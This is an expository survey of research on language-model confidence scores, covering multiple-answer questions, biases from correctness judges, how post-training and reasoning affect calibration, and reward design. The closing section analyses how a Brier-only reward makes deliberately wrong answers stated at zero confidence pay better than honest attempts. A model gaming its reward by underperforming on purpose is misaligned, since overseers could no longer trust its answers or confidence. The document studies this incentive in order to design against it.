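Grouping samples by meaning does not help when a question has several right answers with different meanings. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a request to name one person who received the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the prize, so a model's samples can disagree even when all of them are right. Suppose a model answers two other questions 20 times each, and 18 of the 20 samples are right in both cases. The first question has one right answer, so 18 samples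 agree and the agreement score is 0.9. The second asks for a drug that relieves headaches, and 12 samples name ibuprofen while six name acetaminophen. The share of samples that agree with the answer the user sees is 0.6 if that answer is ibuprofen and 0.3 if it is acetaminophen. The model is equally reliable on both questions, but a reviewer who relied on agreement would check the headache answer first.

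An output can have a low probability and still be right, because the model may split probability among several correct answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, describe the ideal case, in which N equally good answers each have probability 1/N. With four such answers, every output has a probability of 0.25 but is certain to be right. Real models do not divide probability so evenly. In an example from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several answers, the probability was spread over answers such as Italy, Spain and Greece, but the fifth token had a probability of less than 0.001.

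Splitting the probability among several right answers spoils calibration, and it also harms ranking because the number of right answers varies between questions. A question about the two sides in a civil war has two right answers, while a question about desert animals has hundreds. If every question had the same number of equally probable right answers, every score would be divided by the same number and the ranking would not change.

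To measure the effect, Goloburda and colleagues took questions with lists of right answers from MAQA and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in different ways, with human annotators checking the results. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any answer on the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." There are 539 questions of each kind. They tested 16 scores on four open-weight models and GPT-4.1, and all 16 had a lower PRR on the questions with several right answers. Some of the averages over the five models were:

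| Score | PRR, one right answer | PRR, several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Consistency among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so it ranks outputs in reverse order. Accuracy was similar on both kinds of question, so differences in difficulty do not explain the lower values. The PRR of the sequence probability remained well above 0, the value that random removal gives. Stated confidence lost the most on average, which counts somewhat against Wagner and Abend's proposal, but the result varied by model: stated confidence stayed competitive on GPT-4.1 and dropped sharply on Llama 3.3 70B.

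Goloburda and colleagues also wrote a version of each question that was too vague to answer without clarification. Mixing these with the single-answer questions lowered the PRR of the sequence probability to 0.438. Here the scores were too high rather than too low, because the models almost never responded with a clarifying question and instead answered one interpretation with high probability. The experiments did not include reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

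### What the MACE benchmark measured

Wang and colleagues built a larger test, MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation), that controls the number of right answers. It has 12,000 questions from six domains: awards, political offices, regions of countries, types of number, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

All the questions follow templates, such as "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}". Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the subject. Questions about rivers and languages combine several subjects, such as asking for a country through which any of three rivers flows. The facts outside mathematics come from Wikidata, a public database. Ten annotators removed errors and filled in missing answers. The list of right answers needs to be complete,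 because a right answer missing from it would count as an error.

The study compared 15 methods on nine models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged whether answers were right and whether two answers agreed. Methods that need several samples used 20 per question, drawn at temperature 1. For the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, the averages over the six domains, in per cent, were:

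| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from perplexity | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

When a question has more right answers, accuracy rises because the model has more ways to be right, but every score in the table falls. Agreement overstates accuracy by about 3 points on questions with one right answer and understates it by 26 points on questions with six. Someone who checked its calibration only on ordinary trivia would find it nearly correct, and would then badly underestimate the model's accuracy on questions with several right answers.

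The effect on ECE depends on how a score initially compares with accuracy. Between single-answer questions and the full mixture, ECE rose from 0.086 to 0.270 for agreement but fell from 0.306 to 0.196 for perplexity. The perplexity score was far too high on single-answer questions, so the higher accuracy on the full mixture narrowed the gap. Its AUROC still fell from 0.809 to 0.738, so an evaluation that reported only ECE would have shown an improvement even though the score had become worse at ranking answers.

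Wang and colleagues traced the fall in perplexity-based confidence to the start of the answer. They measured the entropy of the first token's distribution, using its 20 most probable tokens. The entropy rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for questions with six. For the question about the 1995 Nobel Prize, a right answer can start with "Martin" or "Frederick", so whichever the model writes has a lower probability than it would if it were the only good start.

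This should affect P(True) less, since checking one proposed answer does not involve choosing among several. For Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) fell by only 4 points, and it hardly changed when the prompt also listed other candidate answers. For Qwen2.5 32B, it rose from 69.5% with one right answer to 78.5% with six. On the full mixture, however, P(True) was less useful than agreement for Llama 3.1 70B, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.753.

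### Why agreement falls more in larger models

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version. The larger models also had the larger falls in the other families. Agreement fell by 17.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini, and in the Qwen2.5 models the fall grew from 1.2 points at 7B to 5.6 at 72B.

Wang and colleagues speculate that larger models have learned more of the right answers. For example, suppose an award had six winners in the given years. A small model that has learned only one of the names will give it on nearly every run, so its agreement is close to 1. A large model that has learned all six might give each on a sixth of its runs, in which case it is always right but its agreement is only about 0.17.

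To test this, they grouped each model's samples by meaning, added up the sequence probabilities in each group, and counted the groups with a total above 0.1. Larger models had more such groups, and the difference grew with the number of right answers. This fits the explanation, but the count includes groups of wrong answers, so it measures knowledge imperfectly.

The link between this count and agreement also varies by model. For GPT-4o, the Spearman correlation between them was between −0.82 and −0.68, depending on the number of right answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, it weakened from −0.39 with one right answer to −0.06 with six, and for the 8B version it was positive throughout. Some negative correlation is expected anyway, because samples spread over more groups tend to agree less. If the explanation is right, stronger models released since the study should show larger falls, but the study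 did not test this.

### Adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is Semantic Confidence Aggregation, or SCA. It takes the 20 sampled answers, computes the sequence probability of each, and adds them up:

SCA = p(s_1) + p(s_2) + … + p(s_20).

The full method first groups the answers by meaning and drops groups whose total is below a threshold. Leaving out both steps made almost no difference, because improbable answers add little to the sum. The sum is meant to let Perl and Reines both count towards confidence instead of against each other. If a model has no good answer and spreads its probability over many poor ones, each sample has a low probability, so the total stays low.

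The method depends on using the probabilities as they are. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing each group's total by the total over all groups. Without a threshold, those shares add up to 1 for every question, so every question gets the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

On the full mixture of questions, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767 for Llama 3.1 70B, against 0.753 for agreement and 0.738 for perplexity. On single-answer questions it brought no gain, with 0.805 against 0.802 for agreement and 0.809 for perplexity. SCA had the highest AUROC on the full mixture for five of the six open-weight models compared. The exception was Qwen2.5 32B, where P(True) reached 0.770 and SCA 0.738. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine, SCA had 0.756 and agreement 0.780. The benefit is therefore small and appears when the number of right answers varies.

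The sum does not fully undo the division of probability. Wang and colleagues note that it can exceed 1, which the total probability of distinct outputs cannot do, so an answer that appears several times must be counted each time. In the headache example, if the sequence probabilities equal the shares of samples, the right answers contribute 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 to the total for the first question, but only 12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 = 9 for the headache question. Counting each distinct answer once would give 0.9 in both cases. This repeated counting may partly explain why SCA's own AUROC still falls from 0.805 to 0.767 as the mixture widens. It also means that SCA gives repeated answers higher scores, so some of its advantage over perplexity may come from measuring agreement as well as probability.

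MACE also covers a narrower range of tasks than people want to use confidence scores for. Its questions are short, factual and built from a few templates, and each has a known, complete list of answers. Wang and colleagues leave longer texts to future work. They call SCA a calibration method, but AUROC measures only ranking, and SCA's total can exceed 1, so it is not a probability of being right.

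SCA also gives every answer to a question the same score. In the headache example, the two wrong samples would receive the same score as the eighteen right ones. A model that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one gets the same total as a model that alternates between two right answers with the same probabilities. SCA is too high for the wrong answer in the first case, whereas agreement would be too low for the right answers in the second. A hospital could use SCA to find questions on which the model has no probable answer, but not to decide which of two conflicting answers to the same question a person should check.

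## How the judging of correctness distorts the comparison of scores

Computing an AUROC, an ECE or a PRR requires a correctness function, a rule for deciding which outputs are right, or how good they are. This function makes mistakes, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that these mistakes can change which confidence score looks best. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 labelled outputs automatically, and only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgements.

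### Four ways to decide whether an output is right

Word-overlap metrics compare the output with a reference text. ROUGE-L, common for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has m words, recall is m divided by the reference length, and precision is m divided by the output length. The usual score, F1, combines them as 2m / (output length + reference length). BLEU, common for translations, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. The F1 used for question answering counts shared words in any order.

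Suppose the reference summary is "The council will close the library in May." A model writes "In May, local officials are shutting the library." This summary is accurate, but its longest shared sequence with the reference has two words, so its ROUGE-L is 4/16 = 0.25. Another model writes "The council will open the library in May." This summary is false, but seven of its eight words match in order, so its ROUGE-L is 14/16 = 0.875. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore count the accurate summary as wrong and the false one as right.

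Embedding metrics, such as BERTScore, compare vectors instead of words. A neural network computes the vectors so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. This helps the metrics match synonyms, but two sentences that differ in one decisive word can also have similar vectors.

A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the output and the reference, and classifies whether the output agrees with the reference. Santilli and colleagues also count AlignScore as a judge. It is a smaller model trained to assess whether one text is consistent with another.

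Researchers use human raters as the standard for checking the other three. Even human labels may measure agreement with a reference rather than truth. Santilli and colleagues, for example, instructed raters to ignore their own knowledge.

For metrics that return a degree of similarity, the cut-off matters a great deal. Ilia and Aziz found that ROUGE-L was among the best automatic methods for labelling trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B when the cut-off was 0.1, but mediocre when it was 0.3.

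### Errors that add noise and errors that change the order

Let a be the share of outputs labelled right that really are right, and b the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose first that the labelling errors are unrelated to the confidence score. Among the outputs that are really right, the mislabelled ones then have the same distribution of scores as the correctly labelled ones, and the same holds among the outputs that are really wrong.

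AUROC compares pairs that consist of one output labelled right and one labelled wrong. Both labels are correct with probability ab, and the first output then has the higher score with a probability equal to the true AUROC. Both labels are incorrect with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which reverses the comparison. In the remaining pairs, both outputs are really right or both are really wrong, so each is equally likely to have the higher score. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

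measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better score still has the higher measured AUROC. This order holds whenever a + b exceeds 1, apart from chance variation in small samples.

The order can change when the errors and the score have a common cause. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are short and right, a quarter long and right, a quarter short and wrong, and a quarter long and wrong. One score simply gives shorter answers higher confidence. It is useless here, with a true AUROC of 0.5. A second score ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.8. Now let the correctness function label every long answer wrong, including the right ones. Only the short right answers keep the label "right", and AUROC compares them with the other three groups:

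| Short right answers compared with | Length score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Long right answers | 1 | 0.5 |
| Short wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Long wrong answers | 1 | 0.8 |
| Measured AUROC (average) | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The useless score now beats the good one, and more data would not correct the result. Santilli and colleagues show that, in general, a score looks better than it is if the correctness function tends to mark wrong outputs as correct when their confidence is high and right outputs as wrong when their confidence is low. The opposite pattern makes a score look worse than it is. Length is one possible cause, and they suggest that rare words could be another, since an unusual word may lower both the model's probability and the overlap with the reference.

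### Output length as the shared cause

If the reference answer is "Paris", the output "Paris" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 1. The output "The capital of France is Paris." has 2/7, or about 0.29, which fails a cut-off of 0.3. Sequence probability also falls as outputs grow longer. A right answer in a full sentence can therefore have a low confidence score and a "wrong" label for the same irrelevant reason. (Recall avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the length of the output, but a model could achieve high recall by listing several answers.)

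Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They asked four open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters to answer four sets of questions, each answer in one brief sentence. They computed the AUROC of eight uncertainty methods under each of seven correctness functions. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods. To find out which functions to trust, they collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The prompted model judge and AlignScore agreed best with the raters.

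The study included two baselines that used only the length of the answer, in tokens or in characters. These baselines were competitive with real uncertainty methods when correctness was judged by word-overlap and embedding metrics, but came last when it was judged by models.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar shifts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the AUROCs of two scores on Natural Questions, where semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings:

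| Model and score | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B, semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |

For Mistral, perplexity ranks first under ROUGE-L but falls far behind under the judge. For Llama, the ranking stays the same and the values change little. The distortion therefore varies by model, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Including five example answers in the prompt reduced the gap between ROUGE-L and the judge in most cases, probably because the models then formatted their answers more like the references.

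This instability also allows a researcher to pick the correctness function that favours a preferred method. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of the question-answering tests when several model judges supplied the labels, but in 44.4% when the correctness function most favourable to it was chosen for each test.

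### When length is a real sign of error

Length did not come last under every model judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer by the judge's labels too. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, perplexity did better, with 0.784 compared with 0.721 for length.

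Exact-match grading can show whether such a result comes from the judge. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded maths and multiple-choice answers by matching the final number or letter, so the length of the preceding text could not affect the label. Length still predicted correctness, reaching an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark.

Human labels lead to the same conclusion for longer texts. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026) used a dataset of summaries and other texts in which annotators had marked every passage that the source document did not support. An output counted as wrong if it had at least one such passage. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of outputs were wrong, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone predicted errors with an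 AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty scores in the study.

This is partly because a summary counts as wrong if it contains even one unsupported claim. If each sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing one, 19% of two-sentence summaries and 65% of ten-sentence summaries would be wrong. A reviewer who checked the longest summaries first would find more faulty ones, but could not use length to choose between two summaries of the same length. Agnimo and colleagues found that length had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 within groups of similar length.

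Comparing outputs of similar length shows what a score predicts beyond what length already predicts. *U-Space* (2026) applied this control to three newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and the AUROC of length alone dropped from 0.686 to 0.524. The control removes the real effect of length along with the false one, so it makes sense to report results both with and without the control.

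### Model judges make errors too

Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges where possible, provided researchers check them against human raters before using them on a new task or dataset. They argue that a judge that makes fewer errors can distort the ranking less. However, the remaining errors may not be random.

Some distortions depend on the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt contained example verdicts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted too many outputs, but a majority of rejections did not make it reject too many. Balancing the examples removed the bias towards acceptance, though the judge's verdicts on individual outputs remained unreliable.

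Verdicts can also change with the judge model, the wording of the prompt and the random draw. *Addressing Pitfalls* estimates that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. It proposes computing the AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halve the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little benefit. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

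Scores can also be distorted when the same model computes the confidence score and judges the answers, because its errors in the two tasks may be correlated. Santilli and colleagues raise this objection, and it applies to part of their own study. One of their methods was a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from a model's internal activations. They trained one version on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge in the evaluation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) avoids this by using a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data.

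The choice of judge may matter less than these objections suggest. Agnimo and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another family. On long texts, the new judge found fewer errors, but the comparison of uncertainty scores hardly changed because both judges ranked the texts similarly.

Ilia and Aziz ran the most direct test, using human labels for answers from four small open-weight models. They compared seven confidence scores under these labels and under a range of automatic ones, and found that labelling errors usually lowered the measured performance of the best scores the most. For trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence was the best score, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 under the more accurate automatic methods and 0.70 under those of middling accuracy.

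Random judging errors would explain part of this pattern, because they shrink the distance between each score's AUROC and 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best scores lose the most. But they would not systematically raise a weak score, as happened with Qwen2.5 7B. One entropy score came last under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the least accurate judging methods, its AUROC rose by 0.29 on average and it ranked near the top.

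A judge's accuracy didn't reliably show how well it would rank confidence scores, either. Even among judges that agreed well with people, some reproduced the human-based ranking much better than others. The ranking depends on which outputs a judge gets wrong, and whether those outputs have high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to check a judge's ranking of scores against the human-based one, as well as checking its labels. They had only 100 labelled answers for each model and set of questions, so chance accounts for some of the variation.

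### Results on translation and summarisation

Ilia and Aziz studied only question answering, as did Santilli and colleagues, who expect similar problems in summarisation, where earlier research had found that metrics depend on length. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of outputs by hand and found that ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a model judge were all adequate for short answers but much less dependable for long ones.

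The problem may be smaller for translation, since the quality metrics that Vashurin and colleagues tested barely varied with length, but those metrics were neural and did not include BLEU. For summaries, *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 uncertainty methods under 31 quality metrics and recommends using several metrics that do not correlate with each other. BLEU and ROUGE are a poor pair because both count shared words.

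Results based on BLEU or ROUGE, such as those of Flores and colleagues on translation and summarisation, are evidence that a confidence score predicts resemblance to a reference text. To treat them as evidence about quality, a reader needs the same result under human ratings or a different kind of metric, and a comparison with output length as a baseline. If a paper has neither, its most doubtful comparisons are between scores that depend on length in different ways, such as sequence probability and its length-normalised version, because the metric's own dependence on length could explain the whole difference.

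## What training does to calibration

Whether a model's probabilities are calibrated depends largely on its training. Base models that answer short questions directly are usually well calibrated, provided that different wordings of the same answer are counted together. Post-trained models are often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning can make a model either overconfident or underconfident. In long texts, even base models drift from the statistics of the writing they were trained on.

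The first evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter, so the next-token distribution gives the model's confidence directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated and became less so after training on human feedback, though a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's calibration also got worse after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

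### Confidence as the share of the largest semantic class

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, took up the harder case of answers in free text. They sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and sort them into semantic classes, which are groups of outputs that give the same answer in different words. The confidence score is agreement among the samples, measured as the share in the largest class. The samples estimate the total probability of each class,

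π(k) = sum of p(z) over all outputs z in class k,

and the confidence C is the largest of these totals. Calibration means that when C is 0.7, the answer of the largest class is right 70% of the time. The score therefore applies to the most common answer, which may differ from the one a user would get in a single run.

### Why training on text can calibrate answers

A base model's training minimises the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its most common answer agrees with the actual text on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every output that gives that answer by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the confidence to 0.6 and the average log loss by about 0.023. If the network could easily learn this adjustment, training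 should already have made it.

The equivalence theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues makes the link exact. They consider every reweighting that multiplies the probabilities in the largest class by e^τ, where τ lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such reweighting lowers its log loss. The reason is visible from a short calculation. For questions with confidence C and accuracy q, the reweighting changes the average loss by

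ln(1 − C + C × e^τ) − q × τ.

At τ = 0 the change in loss is zero and its slope is C − q. A small negative τ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident (C > q), and a small positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident (C < q). If C = q, the loss is lowest at τ = 0, so no reweighting helps.

This theorem has a full proof and holds for any way of grouping outputs. To conclude that real base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps, which they prove only partially. One is the assumption that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version of this assumption, in which the trained network is slightly larger than the smallest one that could represent the improvement.

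The other step concerns when the reweighting is easy to learn. The reweighting applies to whole answers, but a model writes one token at a time, so it would have to adjust the first token's probability before the answer exists. To do this correctly, it would multiply each candidate token's probability by a factor proportional to 1 − g + g × e^τ, where g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from C, g and the original probabilities. This step remains a conjecture because training might not find the adjustment even if a network could represent it.

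Together, the steps suggest the testable hypothesis that a base model is calibrated on questions where it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't predict which answer is right. Predicting this distribution is easy when the question asks for the capital of France and hard when it is a maths problem that takes a page of working.

In this argument, an answer is right if it agrees with the training text, so the theorem does not guarantee calibration against the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike most of the training text. Questions with several correct answers cause a different problem. If half the texts name Martin Perl as a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics and half name Frederick Reines, a model that reproduces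 those frequencies has a confidence of 0.5 in either name. Its answer also matches a randomly chosen text half the time, so it is calibrated by the theorem's standard. But a grader who accepts both names would find it underconfident, much as Wang and colleagues found for agreement among samples.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open-weight Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. Every prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after step-by-step reasoning. Software compared the final maths answers as strings,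 and a Qwen model grouped the factual answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, as measured by SmoothECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05. Answer length and model size made little difference. Some models with less than a billion parameters were often wrong but still well calibrated, because their samples disagreed enough to keep their confidence close to their accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of size seems to depend on the kind of confidence being measured.

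Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about models predicting their own answers. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. They used three answer styles per model, for 15 cases in total. The models were well calibrated where the add-on's prediction was close to the actual distribution. Prediction gaps and calibration errors were both largest for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. Fifteen cases from one model family and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. But the check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess whether a base model is calibrated on a new task before paying anyone to label outputs.

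These results contrast with those of Guo and colleagues, who found severe overconfidence in image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the log loss on unseen text rises, whereas developers of classifiers track the error rate and often keep training while the log loss gets worse.

### What post-training changes

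Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory doesn't predict that these models would be calibrated, because it assumes training on log loss. Log loss, like the Brier score, is lowest on average when the probabilities equal the true frequencies, whereas a reward for correct answers favours always giving the most likely answer, as in the biased coin example.

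Comparing three related models helps separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The first is the base model Mistral 7B. The second, a version of Zephyr, was trained further on example replies, still with log loss. The third was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found the DPO version significantly miscalibrated and the other two better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective, rather than the conversational style of the data, caused the miscalibration. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues attributed miscalibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

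Developers' incentives may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such benchmarks therefore rewards confident guessing.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect of post-training on newer models. They took the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU questions. They also ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The ECEs were:

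| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format added only 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the chat format, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that calibration got worse at both steps.

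Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that this ECE covers all four options of each question, but the values look more like those for the chosen option alone. Post-trained Qwen3 4B chose the wrong option on 27% of the questions in the chat format. If it had put all its probability on its choice every time, the ECE would be 0.27 for the chosen option but only 0.135 over all four, because the three rejected options would each have a score of 0 and be right 9% of the time. The reported value is 0.242, which is too high for an ECE over all four options. The comparison between base and post-trained models holds whichever way the ECE was calculated, but the values may not be comparable with ECEs from other papers.

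Post-training can also make confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which rescaling the scores cannot fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that training on human feedback generally worsened both the ECE and the area under the curve for the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Although the chat format itself had a small effect, it mattered a good deal who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one version the answer stood in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it stood in the user's message. The models gave higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average differences, in percentage points,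 were:

| Form of the confidence score | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect was mostly overconfidence, because the experiment presented all four options in turn and three of them were wrong. The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but on average they totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on the form of the score, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The same pattern held on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

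Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to produce. The main experiment does not test this directly, since most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen. It does rule out flattery of the user as the main influence, because flattery would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. Calibration can be improved without retraining by asking about the answer in a new prompt, as though the user had proposed it. For the open-weight models on MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True) and by 0.261 for confidence in words.

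The results also complicate earlier advice to prefer stated confidence for post-trained models. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, stated confidence combined with a temperature adjustment often had less than half the ECE of the probabilities from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the newer experiments, stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) for all six post-trained models in the chat format. These experiments used newer models, but they also made no temperature adjustment and asked about options that the model had not chosen.

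### Step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. The same models were calibrated when they answered the problems immediately, so the maths itself did not cause the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

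This fits the condition about predicting one's own answers, since the answer depends on working that the model hasn't written yet. The underconfidence comes from comparing a share of samples with the accuracy of the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions to each problem reach the right answer, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 0.6. That score is exactly the chance that a randomly chosen solution is right. A service that samples many solutions and returns the most common answer would therefore need to adjust the score upwards, while one that returns a single solution might not.

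Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the behaviour that earned a high reward. For maths and code, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites several studies that found models trained this way to be systematically overconfident, and concludes that developers have to train for calibration explicitly.

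### Rewarding calibration

One way to train a model to be calibrated is to have it state a confidence c with each answer and to include c in the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of formula matters. Suppose a model can answer a question with probability p of being right. A reward for correctness alone has an expected value of p whatever confidence the model states, so it does not encourage accurate confidence. The negative Brier score does, but even with an accurate confidence its expected value is −p(1 − p). This is less than the 0 that the model could earn by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0.

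Adding the two rewards removes this incentive. The expected value with an accurate confidence becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model gains by answering as well as it can. Tan and colleagues credit this scheme to Damani and colleagues. It fails again if the Brier part has too much weight. For a hard question with p = 0.3, the expected rewards are:

| Reward | Best attempt, c = 0.3 | Deliberately wrong, c close to 0 |
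|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0 |

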